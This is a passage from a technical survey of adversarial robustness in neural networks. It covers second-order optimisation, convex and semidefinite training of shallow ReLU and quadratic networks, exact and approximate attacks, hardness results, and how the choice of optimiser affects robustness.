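Zhang and colleagues compared K-FAC with SGD on ImageNet. The table gives validation accuracies, in per cent, after 90 passes through the data. Both kinds of plain network lack shortcuts and normalisation.

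| Layers and optimiser | Plain ReLU network, $\chi=1$ | Plain network with shaped leaky ReLUs | ResNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50, SGD | 63.7 | 71.0 | 76.3 |
| 50, K-FAC | 72.6 | 74.6 | 76.4 |
| 101, SGD | 41.6 | 70.0 | 77.9 |
| 101, K-FAC | 71.8 | 74.2 | 77.8 |

At 101 layers, shaping alone raised accuracy by 28.4 percentage points and K-FAC alone raised it by 30.2. Using both raised it by 32.6 points, so the two remedies largely solve the same problem. This supports half of the 2014 suggestion, since an existing deep architecture that SGD trained badly became usable with a better optimiser.

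K-FAC did not do this from an arbitrary starting point, because the ReLU networks in the first column already had the ideal weight variance. Martens and colleagues also report that K-FAC was not enough for fast training without shaping, even when combined with earlier initialisation methods. The ResNets did not need K-FAC, because their architecture already made the problem easy enough for SGD.

With shaped units, the main benefit of K-FAC was faster training. SGD eventually matched it on the 50-layer network but needed just over twice as many passes through the data. Some of the difference in the table comes from the batch size of 1,024, which is unfavourable to SGD. With batches of 512, SGD reached 72.7% and K-FAC 74.5%. A K-FAC step normally takes longer than an SGD step, but updating the curvature estimate less often brought the time per step close to that of SGD.

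Training for longer narrowed the gap to ResNets. After 180 passes, the 50-layer shaped network reached 76.0% accuracy with K-FAC, against 76.6% for the ResNet. At 101 layers, they reached 75.9% and 77.6%. After 90 passes, the original Deep Kernel Shaping did almost as well in Zhang and colleagues' tests, with up to 74.3% at 50 layers.

Adding batch normalisation to the plain ReLU networks was a poor substitute for shaping. With SGD, it raised the 50-layer network's accuracy to 72.6%, but the 101-layer network reached only 43.4%.

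### The conflict between non-linearity and trainability

According to these results, most of the difficulty arises at the start of training, whereas in the 2014 argument a model's non-linearity was a fixed property that made it easy or hard to train. A network of many strongly non-linear layers with random weights loses the information that SGD needs, but it becomes trainable if each layer starts out only slightly non-linear. Training can then make the network more non-linear by changing the weights and biases so that units operate in the more curved parts of their response.

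Looks Linear, an earlier initialisation for ReLU networks, shows how quickly this can happen. Martens and colleagues explain that it uses the identity $\max(0,u)-\max(0,-u)=u$. Each ReLU is paired with another that receives the opposite input, and the next layer multiplies their outputs by opposite weights, so the network is exactly linear at first. As soon as training makes the paired weights stop being exact opposites, the kinks no longer cancel. Martens and colleagues had trouble optimising these networks, possibly because their linearity is so easily broken.

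Greater non-linearity would not necessarily have made any of these networks more robust. Poole and colleagues found that chaotic tanh networks turn a circle of inputs into a curve whose curvature grows exponentially with depth. These networks are extremely non-linear in this sense, but they are chaotic because $\chi$ is above 1, which means that small input changes grow from layer to layer. The RBF units of 2014 were non-linear in a way that reduced their response to unfamiliar inputs. Stacked tanh layers with large weights do the opposite, and an optimiser that could train them would still have to make them less sensitive to small input changes.

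Isometry does not guarantee robustness, because an isometric network operating in its nearly linear range would pass on an adversarial perturbation without shrinking it. The experiments on signal propagation and shaping measured training speed and accuracy rather than resistance to attack, so they cannot show how robust such networks become.

They do suggest another way to approach the deep RBF networks that SGD could not train. The equivalent of shaping would be to start with wide units, whose response is almost flat or gently sloped across the data, and narrow them as the centres move towards the images. This might work, because the true gradient was adequate in De Alfaro's networks once substitute gradients had brought them close to a good solution. But the formulas for $\chi$ assume units that apply a function to a weighted sum. RBF units use the distance to a centre, which behaves differently,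 so someone would have to work out the right initial widths for them separately.

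## Shallow networks trained to a guaranteed optimum

K-FAC made some deep networks much more accurate, but nobody knows how close its solutions came to optimal. For networks with a single hidden layer, researchers can sometimes compute weights that provably minimise the training loss, as kernel ridge regression does for kernel machines. They can then test how perfect optimisation affects robustness. In the main experiment of this kind, near-perfect optimisation of the ordinary loss destroyed the network's robustness, while optimising a robust loss in the same way gave a modest improvement over ordinary adversarial training. Theorists have proved that for some simple models, no efficient optimiser can find robust weights in every case.

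### ReLU networks as a convex problem

A network with one hidden layer of ReLUs computes $f(x)=\sum_j\alpha_j\max(0,u_j^\top x)$. Its training loss is not convex. Pilanci and Ergen (2020), in *Neural Networks are Convex Regularizers*, proved that an equivalent convex problem exists if training includes the usual penalty on squared weights, $\frac{\beta}{2}\sum_j(\lVert u_j\rVert^2+\alpha_j^2)$. The construction has four steps:

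1. List the activation patterns. A unit is active on some training examples and inactive on the others. Write this as a diagonal matrix $D$ with a 1 for each active example and a 0 for each inactive one, and let $D_1,\dots,D_P$ be all the patterns that some choice of weights can produce.
2. Fix a pattern. If the rows of $X$ are the training examples, a unit with pattern $D_i$ has the outputs $D_iXu$, which are linear in its weights.
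3. Merge the two layers. The unit contributes $D_iXu\alpha$, so replace the product $u\alpha$ by a single vector, $v_i$ if $\alpha$ is positive and $-w_i$ if it is negative. The inequalities $(2D_i-I)Xv_i\ge0$ ensure that $v_i$ really produces pattern $D_i$, and $w_i$ has to satisfy the same condition.
4. Rewrite the penalty. Doubling $u$ and halving $\alpha$ leaves the output unchanged, so the optimum balances them until $\lVert u\rVert=|\alpha|$. The penalty for the unit is then $\beta\lVert v_i\rVert$.

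The result is

$$\min_{v,w}\;\ell\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{P}D_iX(v_i-w_i),\,y\Big)+\beta\sum_{i=1}^{P}\big(\lVert v_i\rVert+\lVert w_i\rVert\big)$$

subject to those inequalities, where $\ell$ is any convex loss. The penalty sets most of the vectors to zero, and each remaining one becomes a hidden unit with $u=v/\sqrt{\lVert v\rVert}$ and $\alpha=\sqrt{\lVert v\rVert}$ (or $-\sqrt{\lVert w\rVert}$ for a $w$). For example, $v=(3,4)$ has length 5, so it gives $u=(3,4)/\sqrt5$ and $\alpha=\sqrt5$. At most $n+1$ units are necessary for $n$ examples, and any network that is wide enough has the same minimum loss as the convex problem.

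The difficulty is the number of patterns. With two inputs, each training example corresponds to a line through the origin in the plane of possible weights, and a unit switches on or off for that example when its weights cross the line. Forty examples therefore allow at most 80 patterns. For $n$ examples whose data matrix has rank $r$ (the number of independent directions in the data), the limit is

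$$P\le2\sum_{k=0}^{r-1}\binom{n-1}{k}$$

For 11,809 images of 100 pixels each, this is about $10^{247}$. The amount of computation grows polynomially with the number of examples but exponentially with the rank. Pilanci and Ergen note that no method can avoid the exponential growth unless P = NP, which most computer scientists consider very unlikely.

In practice, researchers draw random weights, record the patterns they produce and solve the problem for those patterns only. Bai, Gautam and colleagues proved in *Practical Convex Formulation of Robust One-hidden-layer Neural Network Training* (2021) that once enough patterns have been sampled, one more is unlikely to lower the loss. Bai, Gautam and Sojoudi improved this bound in *Efficient Global Optimization of Two-layer ReLU Networks* (2022), but acknowledged that it does not directly limit the distance from the true optimum. For 600 images,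 the improved bound requires about 24,000 patterns for 95% confidence that another pattern has at most a 5% chance of lowering the loss. Bai and colleagues used only 24 patterns in the MNIST experiment and 36 in the CIFAR-10 experiment, both described below, so the solver's guarantee covers only the problem restricted to those patterns.

In their 2022 paper, Bai and colleagues trained networks to distinguish 2s from 8s on MNIST. SGD ended with a training loss of 422.4 and a test accuracy of 98.86%. A high-precision convex solver reduced the loss to 1.146 but overfitted badly, with a test accuracy of only 70.99%. It took over four hours, compared with 74 seconds for SGD. A faster convex method, which they stopped after ten iterations, had a loss of 223.2 and a test accuracy of 98.90%.

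### Better optimisation with two different objectives

For adversarial training, Bai and colleagues (2021) changed the convex problem so that it accounts for the worst perturbation of every training image. By the linearity argument of 2014, an L-infinity budget of $\varepsilon$ lets an attacker shift the weighted sum $x^\top v$ by up to $\varepsilon\lVert v\rVert_1$, the budget times the sum of the absolute weights. They therefore strengthened the inequalities to

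$$(2D_i-I)Xv_i\ge\varepsilon\lVert v_i\rVert_1$$

and likewise for $w_i$. If the absolute weights add up to 2 and the budget is 0.1, for example, every training image has to keep the unit's weighted sum at least 0.2 away from zero. No permitted perturbation of a training image can then switch a unit on or off.

The network is therefore exactly linear within the budget around each training image, and its worst-case loss has a simple formula. For labels $y_k=\pm1$ and the hinge loss, the loss on image $k$ is

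$$\max\big(0,\;1-y_k\,\theta_k^\top x_k+\varepsilon\lVert\theta_k\rVert_1\big)$$

where $\theta_k$ is the sum of $v_i-w_i$ over the patterns that are active on that image. This is convex, and minimising it requires no search for adversarial examples. The method resists attack by limiting the slope of a locally linear function, which is quite different from the 2014 proposal to make the function more non-linear. It also excludes networks whose units switch within the budget, so its minimum is only an upper bound on the lowest robust loss that a network of this kind can reach.

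Bai and colleagues tested the method on two classes of CIFAR-10, using 600 images reduced to 147 values each. They set $\varepsilon=10$, presumably on a pixel scale of 0 to 255. The networks trained with the convex method had at most 72 hidden units. The PGD attack took 40 steps, and the results are averages over seven runs.

| Training loss | Optimiser | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Final training objective |
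|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Gradient descent | 79.6% | 45.6% | 0.315 |
| Ordinary | Convex solver | 81.0% | 0.4% | 0.007 |
| Robust | Gradient descent on PGD examples | 76.6% | 62.4% | 0.822 |
| Robust | Convex solver | 78.4% | 66.8% | 0.651 |

With the ordinary loss, the convex solver reached a training objective about 45 times lower than gradient descent did, with slightly higher clean accuracy but almost none of the robustness. This is probably because fitting all 600 images almost perfectly takes large weights, which also amplify small changes to the pixels. If imperfect optimisation of the ordinary loss caused adversarial vulnerability, one would expect the convex solver's network to be more robust, not less.

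With the robust loss, the convex solver gained 4.4 percentage points over gradient descent under PGD. The training objectives suggest that gradient descent had not reached the optimum. PGD can miss the worst perturbation, so the true robust objective of the network trained by gradient descent is at least about 0.822, whereas the convex method guarantees that its own is at most 0.651. Better optimisation may therefore explain some of the gain, but the fixed activation patterns may also have contributed by making the network smoother around the training images.

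Changing the objective had a larger effect, adding 16.8 points with gradient descent and about 66 with the convex solver. These figures come from a small task and a PGD attack of moderate strength, so the true robust accuracies could be lower. But the second network's near-total failure is certain, because a stronger attack could only have lowered its accuracy further.

A second dataset, with five measurements from each of several hundred mammograms, gave similar results. With the ordinary loss, the convex solver lowered the training objective from 0.414 to 0.243, and accuracy under PGD fell from 52.8% to 31.1%. With the robust loss, accuracy under PGD was 75.7% for the convex solver and 74.0% for gradient descent. The convex solver's robust objective was higher, at 0.966 compared with 0.696, so its small advantage in accuracy is not evidence of better optimisation.

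### Quadratic units and the exact L2 attack

For quadratic units, the convex problem does not grow exponentially. Bartan and Pilanci (2021), in *Neural Spectrahedra and Semidefinite Lifts*, considered networks with one hidden layer and the activation $\sigma(t)=at^2+bt+c$. Adding up the units gives

$$f(x)=a\,x^\top\Big(\sum_j\alpha_ju_ju_j^\top\Big)x+b\Big(\sum_j\alpha_ju_j\Big)^{\!\top}x+c\sum_j\alpha_j$$

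The output depends on the weights only through the three sums, and it is linear in those sums. Training can therefore optimise the sums directly and recover the individual units afterwards.

The sums have to come from actual units, which in this formulation have input weights of length 1. For the units with positive $\alpha_j$, put the sums into one matrix:

$$Z=\begin{bmatrix}\sum_j\alpha_ju_ju_j^\top&\sum_j\alpha_ju_j\\\sum_j\alpha_ju_j^\top&\sum_j\alpha_j\end{bmatrix}$$

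This matrix has no negative eigenvalues, and the diagonal entries of its upper-left block add up to its bottom-right entry. Bartan and Pilanci showed that every matrix with these two properties can be split into units of length 1. A second matrix represents the units with negative $\alpha_j$. If the penalty is $\beta\sum_j|\alpha_j|$, training becomes a semidefinite program, which is a convex problem over matrices without negative eigenvalues. Standard software can solve it in polynomial time. A network with 784-pixel inputs needs at most 1,570 hidden units.

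This method works because the network is a single quadratic function of the input, however many units it has. It does not apply to the deep quadratic models of 2014, which would compute polynomials of much higher degree.

A quadratic function also allows an exact attack under an L2 budget. Around a given input, the score of the correct class is

$$f(x+\delta)=h+g^\top\delta+\delta^\top Q\,\delta$$

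and the attacker wants the lowest value with $\lVert\delta\rVert\le r$. Specialists call this a trust-region problem, after optimisation methods that trust a quadratic approximation only within a certain distance. It may not be convex, since $Q$ can have negative eigenvalues, but a perturbation is the global minimum exactly when some number $\lambda\ge0$ satisfies

$$(Q+\lambda I)\,\delta=-\tfrac12g$$

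and $Q+\lambda I$ has no negative eigenvalues. Unless the minimum lies inside the budget, $\delta$ must also have length $r$. A larger $\lambda$ gives a shorter $\delta$, so apart from a special case that needs a small correction, the attacker only has to search for one number.

Suppose the score is $h+4.8\delta_1+1.6\delta_2+\delta_1^2-2\delta_2^2$ and the budget is 1. With $\lambda=3$, the equation gives $\delta_1=-2.4/4=-0.6$ and $\delta_2=-0.8/1=-0.8$. This perturbation has length 1 and lowers the score by 5.08. A single step of length 1 along the gradient lowers it by only 4.36. An input with $h=4.7$ would therefore keep a positive score under the one-step attack but not under the exact one.

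Kuelbs, Lall and Pilanci (2024), in *Adversarial Training of Polynomial and ReLU Activation Networks via Convex Optimization*, built the exact attack into training. The score stays at or above $w$ for every perturbation within the budget exactly when some $\lambda\ge0$ makes the following matrix free of negative eigenvalues:

$$\begin{bmatrix}Q+\lambda I&\tfrac12g\\\tfrac12g^\top&h-\lambda r^2-w\end{bmatrix}$$

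Since $Q$, $g$ and $h$ depend linearly on the matrices being trained, adversarial training remains a semidefinite program. Unlike the robust ReLU method, it minimises the true worst-case loss rather than an upper bound. The quadratic network for the concentric spheres was trained without such a worst-case loss.

Kuelbs and colleagues solved both the ordinary and the robust training problems exactly on two small datasets, so differences between the models cannot come from imperfect optimisation. On the Wisconsin Breast Cancer dataset, both models had 99.3% clean accuracy. Under an L-infinity attack of size 0.9, the ordinary model kept 15.0% accuracy and the robust one 76.4%. On the Ionosphere dataset of radar signals, the ordinary model had 83.1% clean accuracy and the robust one 80.3%. Under an attack of size 0.25, the ordinary model's accuracy fell to 52.1% and the robust one's to 64.8%.

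Kuelbs and colleagues attacked with FGSM, which can miss the worst perturbation of a quadratic function, but they also calculated the exact L2 distance from correctly classified test points to the decision boundary. On the breast cancer data, the average distance grew as they raised the training budget from 0 to about 1.5, and clean accuracy stayed above 99%. Beyond a budget of 2.3, the model predicted the same class for every input, because the regions around examples of different classes overlapped too much.

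They also retrained the last two layers of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. With robust ReLU layers, accuracy under an attack of size 8/255 rose from 17.0% to 40.1%, while clean accuracy fell from 94.0% to 92.0%. This experiment is weaker evidence about guaranteed optima, because they trained the new layers with Adam and the robust loss covers changes to the features from the earlier layers, whereas an attacker changes pixels. The attack also seems fairly weak, since it left the undefended network with 17.0% accuracy, while PGD left the ordinary network of Mądry and colleagues with much less at the same attack size.

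### Why the L-infinity attack is harder

Under an L-infinity budget, the exact attack on a linear function is easy to compute because the best direction for each pixel can be chosen separately. In a quadratic function, the best direction for one pixel depends on the others. For example, if the score contains the term $3\delta_1\delta_2$, the attacker lowers that term by moving the two pixels in opposite directions, but lowering other terms may require moving them together. If all the quadratic terms are products of different pixels, some corner of the box of allowed perturbations is optimal, but with 784 pixels the box has $2^{784}$ corners, about $10^{236}$. Finding the best corner is NP-hard in general, so no efficient method works for every case unless P = NP.

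*On Robustness to Adversarial Examples and Polynomial Optimization* (Awasthi, Dutta and Vijayaraghavan, 2019) gives an efficient approximate attack on quadratic classifiers. For a classifier with $n$ inputs, the attack either proves that no adversarial example exists within a budget of $\delta$ or finds one within $C\delta\sqrt{\log n}$, where $C$ is a constant. It turns the search into a semidefinite program by replacing the change to each input with a vector of length at most $\delta$, and the product of two changes with the inner product of their vectors. If the program's optimal value is not enough to change the classifier's answer, no adversarial example exists within the budget.

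Otherwise, the method turns the vectors back into numbers by combining them with a random vector. On average, the resulting perturbation does as much damage as the solution of the program, and repeated random draws find one that does at least as much. However, some pixels may change by more than the budget. Each pixel's random part is normally distributed with a standard deviation of at most $\delta$, and the largest of 784 such values is typically about 3.3 standard deviations from zero. The largest of $n$ values grows in proportion to $\sqrt{\log n}$, which explains the factor in the theorem.

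Awasthi and colleagues adapted this attack to ReLU networks with one hidden layer, though without the same guarantee. They tested it on a network with 1,024 hidden units, adversarially trained on MNIST with PGD. At a budget of 0.3, their attack fooled the network on 297 of 300 images where PGD had succeeded and on 244 of 800 where PGD had failed, so PGD had considerably overestimated the robustness of even this shallow network. The new attack took about 200 seconds per image, which is too slow for adversarial training.

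### When robust learning is hard to compute

Awasthi and colleagues also asked whether an efficient algorithm can learn a robust classifier when one exists. They considered linear threshold functions, which classify by the sign of $b^\top x+c$, and quadratic ones, which use the sign of $x^\top Ax+b^\top x+c$. Without the robustness requirement, both types can be learned efficiently if some function of that type classifies all the data correctly. Even a quadratic function is linear in its coefficients, so each training example gives one linear inequality, and standard methods solve the resulting system efficiently.

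For robust learning, they assume that some function of the given type makes no errors under an L-infinity budget of $\delta$. The algorithm has to find a function of the same type with few errors under a possibly smaller budget, $\delta/\gamma$. A factor of $\gamma=1$ means that it loses none of the budget. They proved that:

- efficient algorithms can learn linear threshold functions with $\gamma=1$;
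- efficient algorithms can learn quadratic threshold functions with $\gamma$ proportional to $\sqrt{\log n}$;
- under standard complexity assumptions, no efficient algorithm can learn quadratic threshold functions if $\gamma$ has to grow more slowly than $(\log n)^c$, where $c$ is a positive constant;
- with $\gamma=1$, no efficient algorithm can even guarantee an error rate below one quarter for quadratic threshold functions.

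Learning a quadratic function robustly is still a convex problem, because requiring a correct answer under each possible perturbation adds one linear inequality. But there are infinitely many of these inequalities, and checking whether a candidate function satisfies them all means solving the attacker's problem. Training can therefore be intractable, even though it is convex, if computing the exact attack is intractable.

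The hardness proof starts from a difficult quadratic optimisation problem with matrix $A$. Awasthi and colleagues construct roughly $n^2$ labelled points such that any quadratic function that classifies them correctly must be close to $x^\top Ax-z$, where $z$ is an extra input. Whether this function is robust depends on the largest value of $x^\top Ax$ in the permitted box, so an efficient robust learner would also solve the original problem.

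Awasthi and colleagues note that their learning method works for other norms if a suitable attack exists. Since the L2 attack on a quadratic function can be computed exactly and efficiently, quadratic threshold functions should be learnable under an L2 budget with $\gamma=1$.

Bubeck and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, considered why all known learning algorithms produce vulnerable classifiers. Perhaps no robust classifier exists, finding one takes too much data, or the data are sufficient but the computation is infeasible. If none of these is true, then, as Goodfellow and colleagues hoped in 2014, an efficient method exists but nobody has found it yet.

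Bubeck and colleagues proved that the third situation can occur. They constructed classification tasks where a modest number of examples contains enough information to find a robust classifier, but no efficient algorithm in the statistical query model can find one. Algorithms in this model learn about the data only through approximate averages, much as gradient descent uses average gradients. For these tasks, replacing SGD with a more sophisticated method that also relies on such averages would not help.

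These proofs concern the worst case and use data designed to be difficult, so they do not show that photographs or handwritten digits pose such problems. Natural images have a lot of structure that a learning algorithm may be able to use, and many NP-hard problems have practical instances that are easy to solve. The hardness result for quadratic functions applies only to algorithms that must output a quadratic function, so an algorithm without that restriction might still learn a robust classifier from the same data. The theorems also describe how difficulty grows with the number of inputs, which does not determine how hard a task with a fixed number of pixels is.

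Computational limits can also restrict the attacker. *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* (2019) proves that there is a learning task with adversarial examples that an attacker with limited computing power cannot find. This task is also a constructed one, and it is unclear whether any natural task has the same property.

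## How the choice of optimiser affects robustness

The convex solvers in the previous experiments changed robustness by reaching a different training loss. Optimisers can also affect robustness when they reach the same loss, because they can arrive at different weights. A model with more parameters than training examples can usually fit its data perfectly in many ways, and the training algorithm determines which one it learns. This is called the algorithm's implicit bias. For linear models, the implicit bias determines exactly which attacks the trained model resists best. In deep networks, the choice of optimiser also affects robustness, but usually far less than adversarial training does.

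### Margins and norms in linear models

A linear classifier for two classes predicts the sign of $w^\top x$, so it is right about an example with label $y=\pm1$ when $y\,w^\top x$ is positive. As before, an attacker with an L-infinity budget of $\varepsilon$ can lower this number by $\varepsilon\lVert w\rVert_1$, so the L-infinity distance from the example to the decision boundary is

$$\frac{y\,w^\top x}{\lVert w\rVert_1}$$

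For an L2 budget, the divisor is the Euclidean length of the weight vector, $\lVert w\rVert_2$. An L1 budget limits the sum of the absolute changes, so the attacker's best option is to change only the input whose weight has the largest absolute value. The divisor is then that absolute value, $\lVert w\rVert_\infty$.

*Bridging the Gap Between Adversarial Robustness and Optimization Bias* (Faghri, Gowal and colleagues, 2021) combined these formulas with a known result about steepest descent. Steepest descent methods all take the step that lowers the loss fastest for its length, but they measure length in different norms. Gradient descent uses the L2 norm. Sign descent uses L-infinity and moves every weight by the same amount. Coordinate descent uses L1 and changes only the weight with the largest gradient.

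Suppose a linear classifier can get every training example right, the loss is exponential and the steps are small enough. The weights $w$ then grow without limit, but their direction converges to one that maximises the smallest value of $y\,w^\top x$ relative to the norm of $w$, where the norm is the one used to measure the steps. Gradient descent therefore gives the greatest possible robustness to L2 attacks, coordinate descent to L-infinity attacks and sign descent to L1 attacks. So sign descent is the wrong choice against FGSM, which is an L-infinity attack, even though both take the sign of a gradient.

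For example, a training set might contain the point (2, 1) labelled +1 and the point (−2, −1) labelled −1. Multiplying each point by its label gives (2, 1) in both cases, so gradient descent starting from zero moves the weights in the direction (2, 1). Coordinate descent changes only the first weight, and sign descent changes both equally. All three methods classify the data perfectly and can bring the loss arbitrarily close to zero, but they leave the points at different distances from the decision boundary.

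| Method | Direction of the weights | L-infinity distance | L2 distance | L1 distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | (2, 1) | 1.67 | 2.24 | 2.50 |
| Coordinate descent | (1, 0) | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Sign descent | (1, 1) | 1.50 | 2.12 | 3.00 |

An L-infinity attack with a budget of 1.8 would fool two of these models but not the one from coordinate descent. The differences can be much larger with more inputs. If the point has one coordinate of 10 and 99 of 1, the L-infinity distances are 10 for coordinate descent, 1.83 for gradient descent and 1.09 for sign descent.

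Faghri and colleagues confirmed the pattern on random data with 100 inputs and between 3 and 100 training points. For each kind of attack, the predicted optimiser found the most robust classifier, and its advantage grew as the number of training points fell. They measured robustness at the training points, so the experiment does not show how well the models would handle new data.

The same solutions can be reached without a special optimiser. A very small penalty on the L1 norm of the weights leads to the same classifier as coordinate descent. Adversarial training also leads to it, if the perturbation budget used in training is the largest that a linear classifier can withstand on these data. Choosing the right optimiser removes the need to search for that budget, but it cannot make a linear model more robust than adversarial training could.

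The way a model is parametrised also affects its robustness. A network of two convolutional layers without activation functions still computes a linear function, but gradient descent on its weights favours solutions whose Fourier transform, which describes the weights as a sum of waves, has a small L1 norm. The resulting model best resists perturbations in which no single frequency is strong. An ordinary linear model trained by gradient descent has a different bias and therefore a different guarantee.

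Faghri and his colleagues conclude that linear models are not inherently vulnerable, contrary to the linearity hypothesis of 2014, and that how robust they can be depends on the data. The distance formula also holds for non-linear models if the gradient of the score replaces the weights, but only when the model is linear for all perturbations within the budget. Gradient masking would make the calculated distance too large.

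### Why adaptive methods can be less robust

Adam and RMSProp divide the gradient for each weight by a running average of its recent size. Without the running averages, both reduce to sign descent. *Adaptive versus Standard Descent Methods and Robustness Against Adversarial Examples* (Khoury, 2020) studies the effect of such adaptive methods in a constructed linear problem. One input gives the correct label, two are always 1, and each training example also has its own inputs, which are zero for all other examples. If its weights start at zero, an adaptive method learns weights of equal size for every input that is nonzero in any training example.

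With 100 training examples per class, an L-infinity perturbation of 0.005 is enough to change the adaptive model's answer on a correctly classified new example. The gradient descent model requires about 0.25, and a classifier that used only the first input would withstand anything below 1. The distances above show that L-infinity robustness requires a small sum of absolute weights, while a small largest weight protects against L1 attacks. Khoury found the adaptive model's result surprising because its largest weight is small, which might be expected to help it resist L-infinity attacks. The example is also extreme because the adaptive model labels every new example as positive, so the two models are not equally accurate.

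In linear regression, adversarial training largely removes the ambiguity that the optimiser would otherwise resolve. If the attacker has an L2 budget of $\varepsilon$, the worst-case squared error is

$$\frac12\sum_i\Big(|w^\top x_i-y_i|+\varepsilon\lVert w\rVert_2\Big)^2$$

Khoury proved that this loss is convex and has a single minimum, except possibly at one value of $\varepsilon$. Any optimiser that reaches the minimum therefore finds the same weights. The ordinary squared error lacks the term for the size of the weights, so solutions that fit the data equally well have the same error.

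Ma, Pan and Farahmand (2023), in *Understanding the robustness difference between stochastic gradient descent and adaptive gradient methods*, explain the difference by directions in which the training data do not vary. The earlier example of the point (2, 1) illustrates this with a target output of 5 and a squared-error loss. The data never vary along (1, −2), so the component of the weights in that direction has no effect on the training loss. Gradient descent from zero ends at (2, 1), which has no component in that direction. Sign descent moves along (1, 1), which does, and ends at (5/3, 5/3). Both solutions fit the data exactly, but the worst-case loss under an L2 budget is proportional to the squared length of the weights, which is 5 for gradient descent and 5.56 for sign descent.

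The adversarial loss is therefore 11% higher for sign descent. In a test with three inputs, Ma and colleagues found a difference of about 15%. Gradient descent is not ideal either, because it also leaves any random initial weights in unused directions unchanged.

In photographs, the nearest equivalent of an unused direction is a weak or fine pattern. Ma and colleagues removed more than half of the frequency components from training images, and accuracy on the original test images hardly fell. They then added noise to the test images, one frequency band at a time. Noise in the lowest band affected all the networks about equally, but noise in higher bands usually harmed networks trained with Adam or RMSProp more than those trained with SGD. This fits the explanation from linear models, although the experiment used random noise instead of an attack.

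### SGD and adaptive methods in deep networks

Ma and colleagues trained networks on seven image datasets with SGD and two adaptive optimisers, choosing the learning rate that gave the best validation accuracy. Clean accuracy was similar for all three optimisers, but SGD had the highest robustness score on every dataset. Its lead over the better adaptive method ranged from 3.5 percentage points on SVHN to 16.4 on Caltech101.

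These scores average the accuracy under Gaussian noise, L2 attacks and L-infinity attacks, so they do not give the robust accuracy for any one attack. The perturbation budgets differed between datasets and must have been fairly small, because the SGD networks scored 63.2% on CIFAR-10. Even if the noise had caused no errors, accuracy under the two attacks would have averaged about 45%, compared with 3.5% for the ordinary network of Mądry and colleagues under PGD at 8/255. The result is evidence that SGD helps against small perturbations, but it does not imply useful robustness at the usual budget.

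Ma and colleagues attribute the difference in robustness to the Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio of output change to input change. They multiplied the constants of the layers to get an upper bound for each network, and the bound was lowest for SGD on all seven datasets. However, differences in the bound do not predict differences in robustness well. On CIFAR-100, the bounds were 40.4 for SGD and 41.7 for RMSProp, but their robustness scores differed by 8.1 percentage points. On Imagenette, RMSProp had a lower bound than Adam but was slightly less robust. Such bounds are loose, and multiplying all of a network's output scores by a positive constant changes its bound without changing its answers.

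Khoury found a less consistent advantage when he compared SGD, SGD with momentum, Adam, Adagrad (another adaptive method) and RMSProp on MNIST and CIFAR-10. His attacks included PGD with random restarts and a gradient-free attack, and he counted an image as broken if any attack succeeded. The score, from 0 to 1, was the robust accuracy averaged over all budgets from zero to a fixed maximum. The table gives the range across the five optimisers.

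| Test | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, L-infinity | 0.22–0.33 | 0.61–0.66 |
| MNIST, L2 | 0.41–0.49 | 0.51–0.56 |
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity | 0.02–0.06 | 0.22–0.26 |
| CIFAR-10, L2 | 0.15–0.19 | 0.47–0.51 |

In each test, the worst optimiser with adversarial training did better than the best one without it. These two scores were close only for L2 attacks on MNIST. With ordinary training on CIFAR-10, the best optimiser scored 0.04 higher than the worst, whereas adversarial training raised even the lowest score by 0.20 under L-infinity attacks and 0.32 under L2 attacks.

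Khoury concludes that non-adaptive methods consistently produce more robust models. With ordinary training, however, adaptive methods came first in two of the four tests: RMSProp on MNIST under L-infinity attacks and Adagrad on CIFAR-10 under L2 attacks. SGD without momentum scored lowest on CIFAR-10 under L-infinity attacks. Khoury trained only one final model for each combination, so differences of 0.01 or 0.02 may be due to chance.

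With adversarial training, SGD with or without momentum came first or tied for first in all four tests. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, networks trained using SGD with momentum kept 45% accuracy, compared with 34% for RMSProp. The optimiser can therefore make a noticeable difference even when the objective includes the attack, although Khoury could try fewer settings here because adversarial training takes so much compute.

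The two studies also chose their settings differently, which may explain part of their disagreement. Khoury selected the settings that gave the best robustness on validation images, while Ma and colleagues selected those that gave the best clean accuracy. An adaptive method may be less robust at its most accurate learning rate than at another. If so, Khoury's results better indicate how robust a network each optimiser can produce, and those of Ma and colleagues better indicate how robust it will be when nobody tunes for robustness.

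### Sharpness-aware minimisation and Muon

Sharpness-aware minimisation trains a model to have a low loss even after a small, harmful change to its parameters. It minimises

$$\max_{\lVert\nu\rVert_2\le\rho}L(\theta+\nu,x,y)$$

averaged over the training data, where $\nu$ is the change to the parameters and $\rho$ limits its size. This resembles adversarial training, except that the perturbation affects the weights instead of the image. For a linear model, the difference is important. The worst change to the weights lowers the score by $\rho\lVert x\rVert_2$, which does not depend on the weights at all. The worst change to the input lowers it by $\varepsilon\lVert w\rVert_2$, so only adversarial training directly penalises large weights.

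In a network with two linear layers, $v^\top Wx$, a change of norm $\rho$ to the first layer, $W$, can lower the score by $\rho\lVert v\rVert_2\lVert x\rVert_2$. Sharpness-aware minimisation therefore favours a smaller $v$, which can also make the output less sensitive to the input. This is a reason to expect some improvement in the robustness of deeper networks, but it doesn't guarantee robustness for a particular perturbation budget.

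Muon, a newer optimiser for weight matrices, averages recent gradients. It then replaces the result with a nearby matrix whose singular values are all about 1, so the update has about the same strength in every direction. Without the averaging, this is steepest descent in the spectral norm, the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch a vector. In a linear model with a single output, the spectral norm is the L2 norm of the weights, so Muon moves in the same direction as gradient descent and has no advantage over it.

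In a layer with several outputs, a small spectral norm limits how much an L2 perturbation can change the scores. It protects much less against L-infinity attacks, because many small weights can have a small L2 norm but a large sum of absolute values. These arguments apply only to single layers, so finding out how robust Muon makes a deep model requires testing trained networks with strong attacks.

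### Random networks are already vulnerable

An optimiser usually starts from random weights, and a network with random weights can already have adversarial examples. Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri proved this in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (2021) for networks of fixed depth whose layers are wide enough and do not differ too much in width. An untrained network has not learned any correct labels, so an adversarial example here means a small change to the input that reverses the sign of the output.

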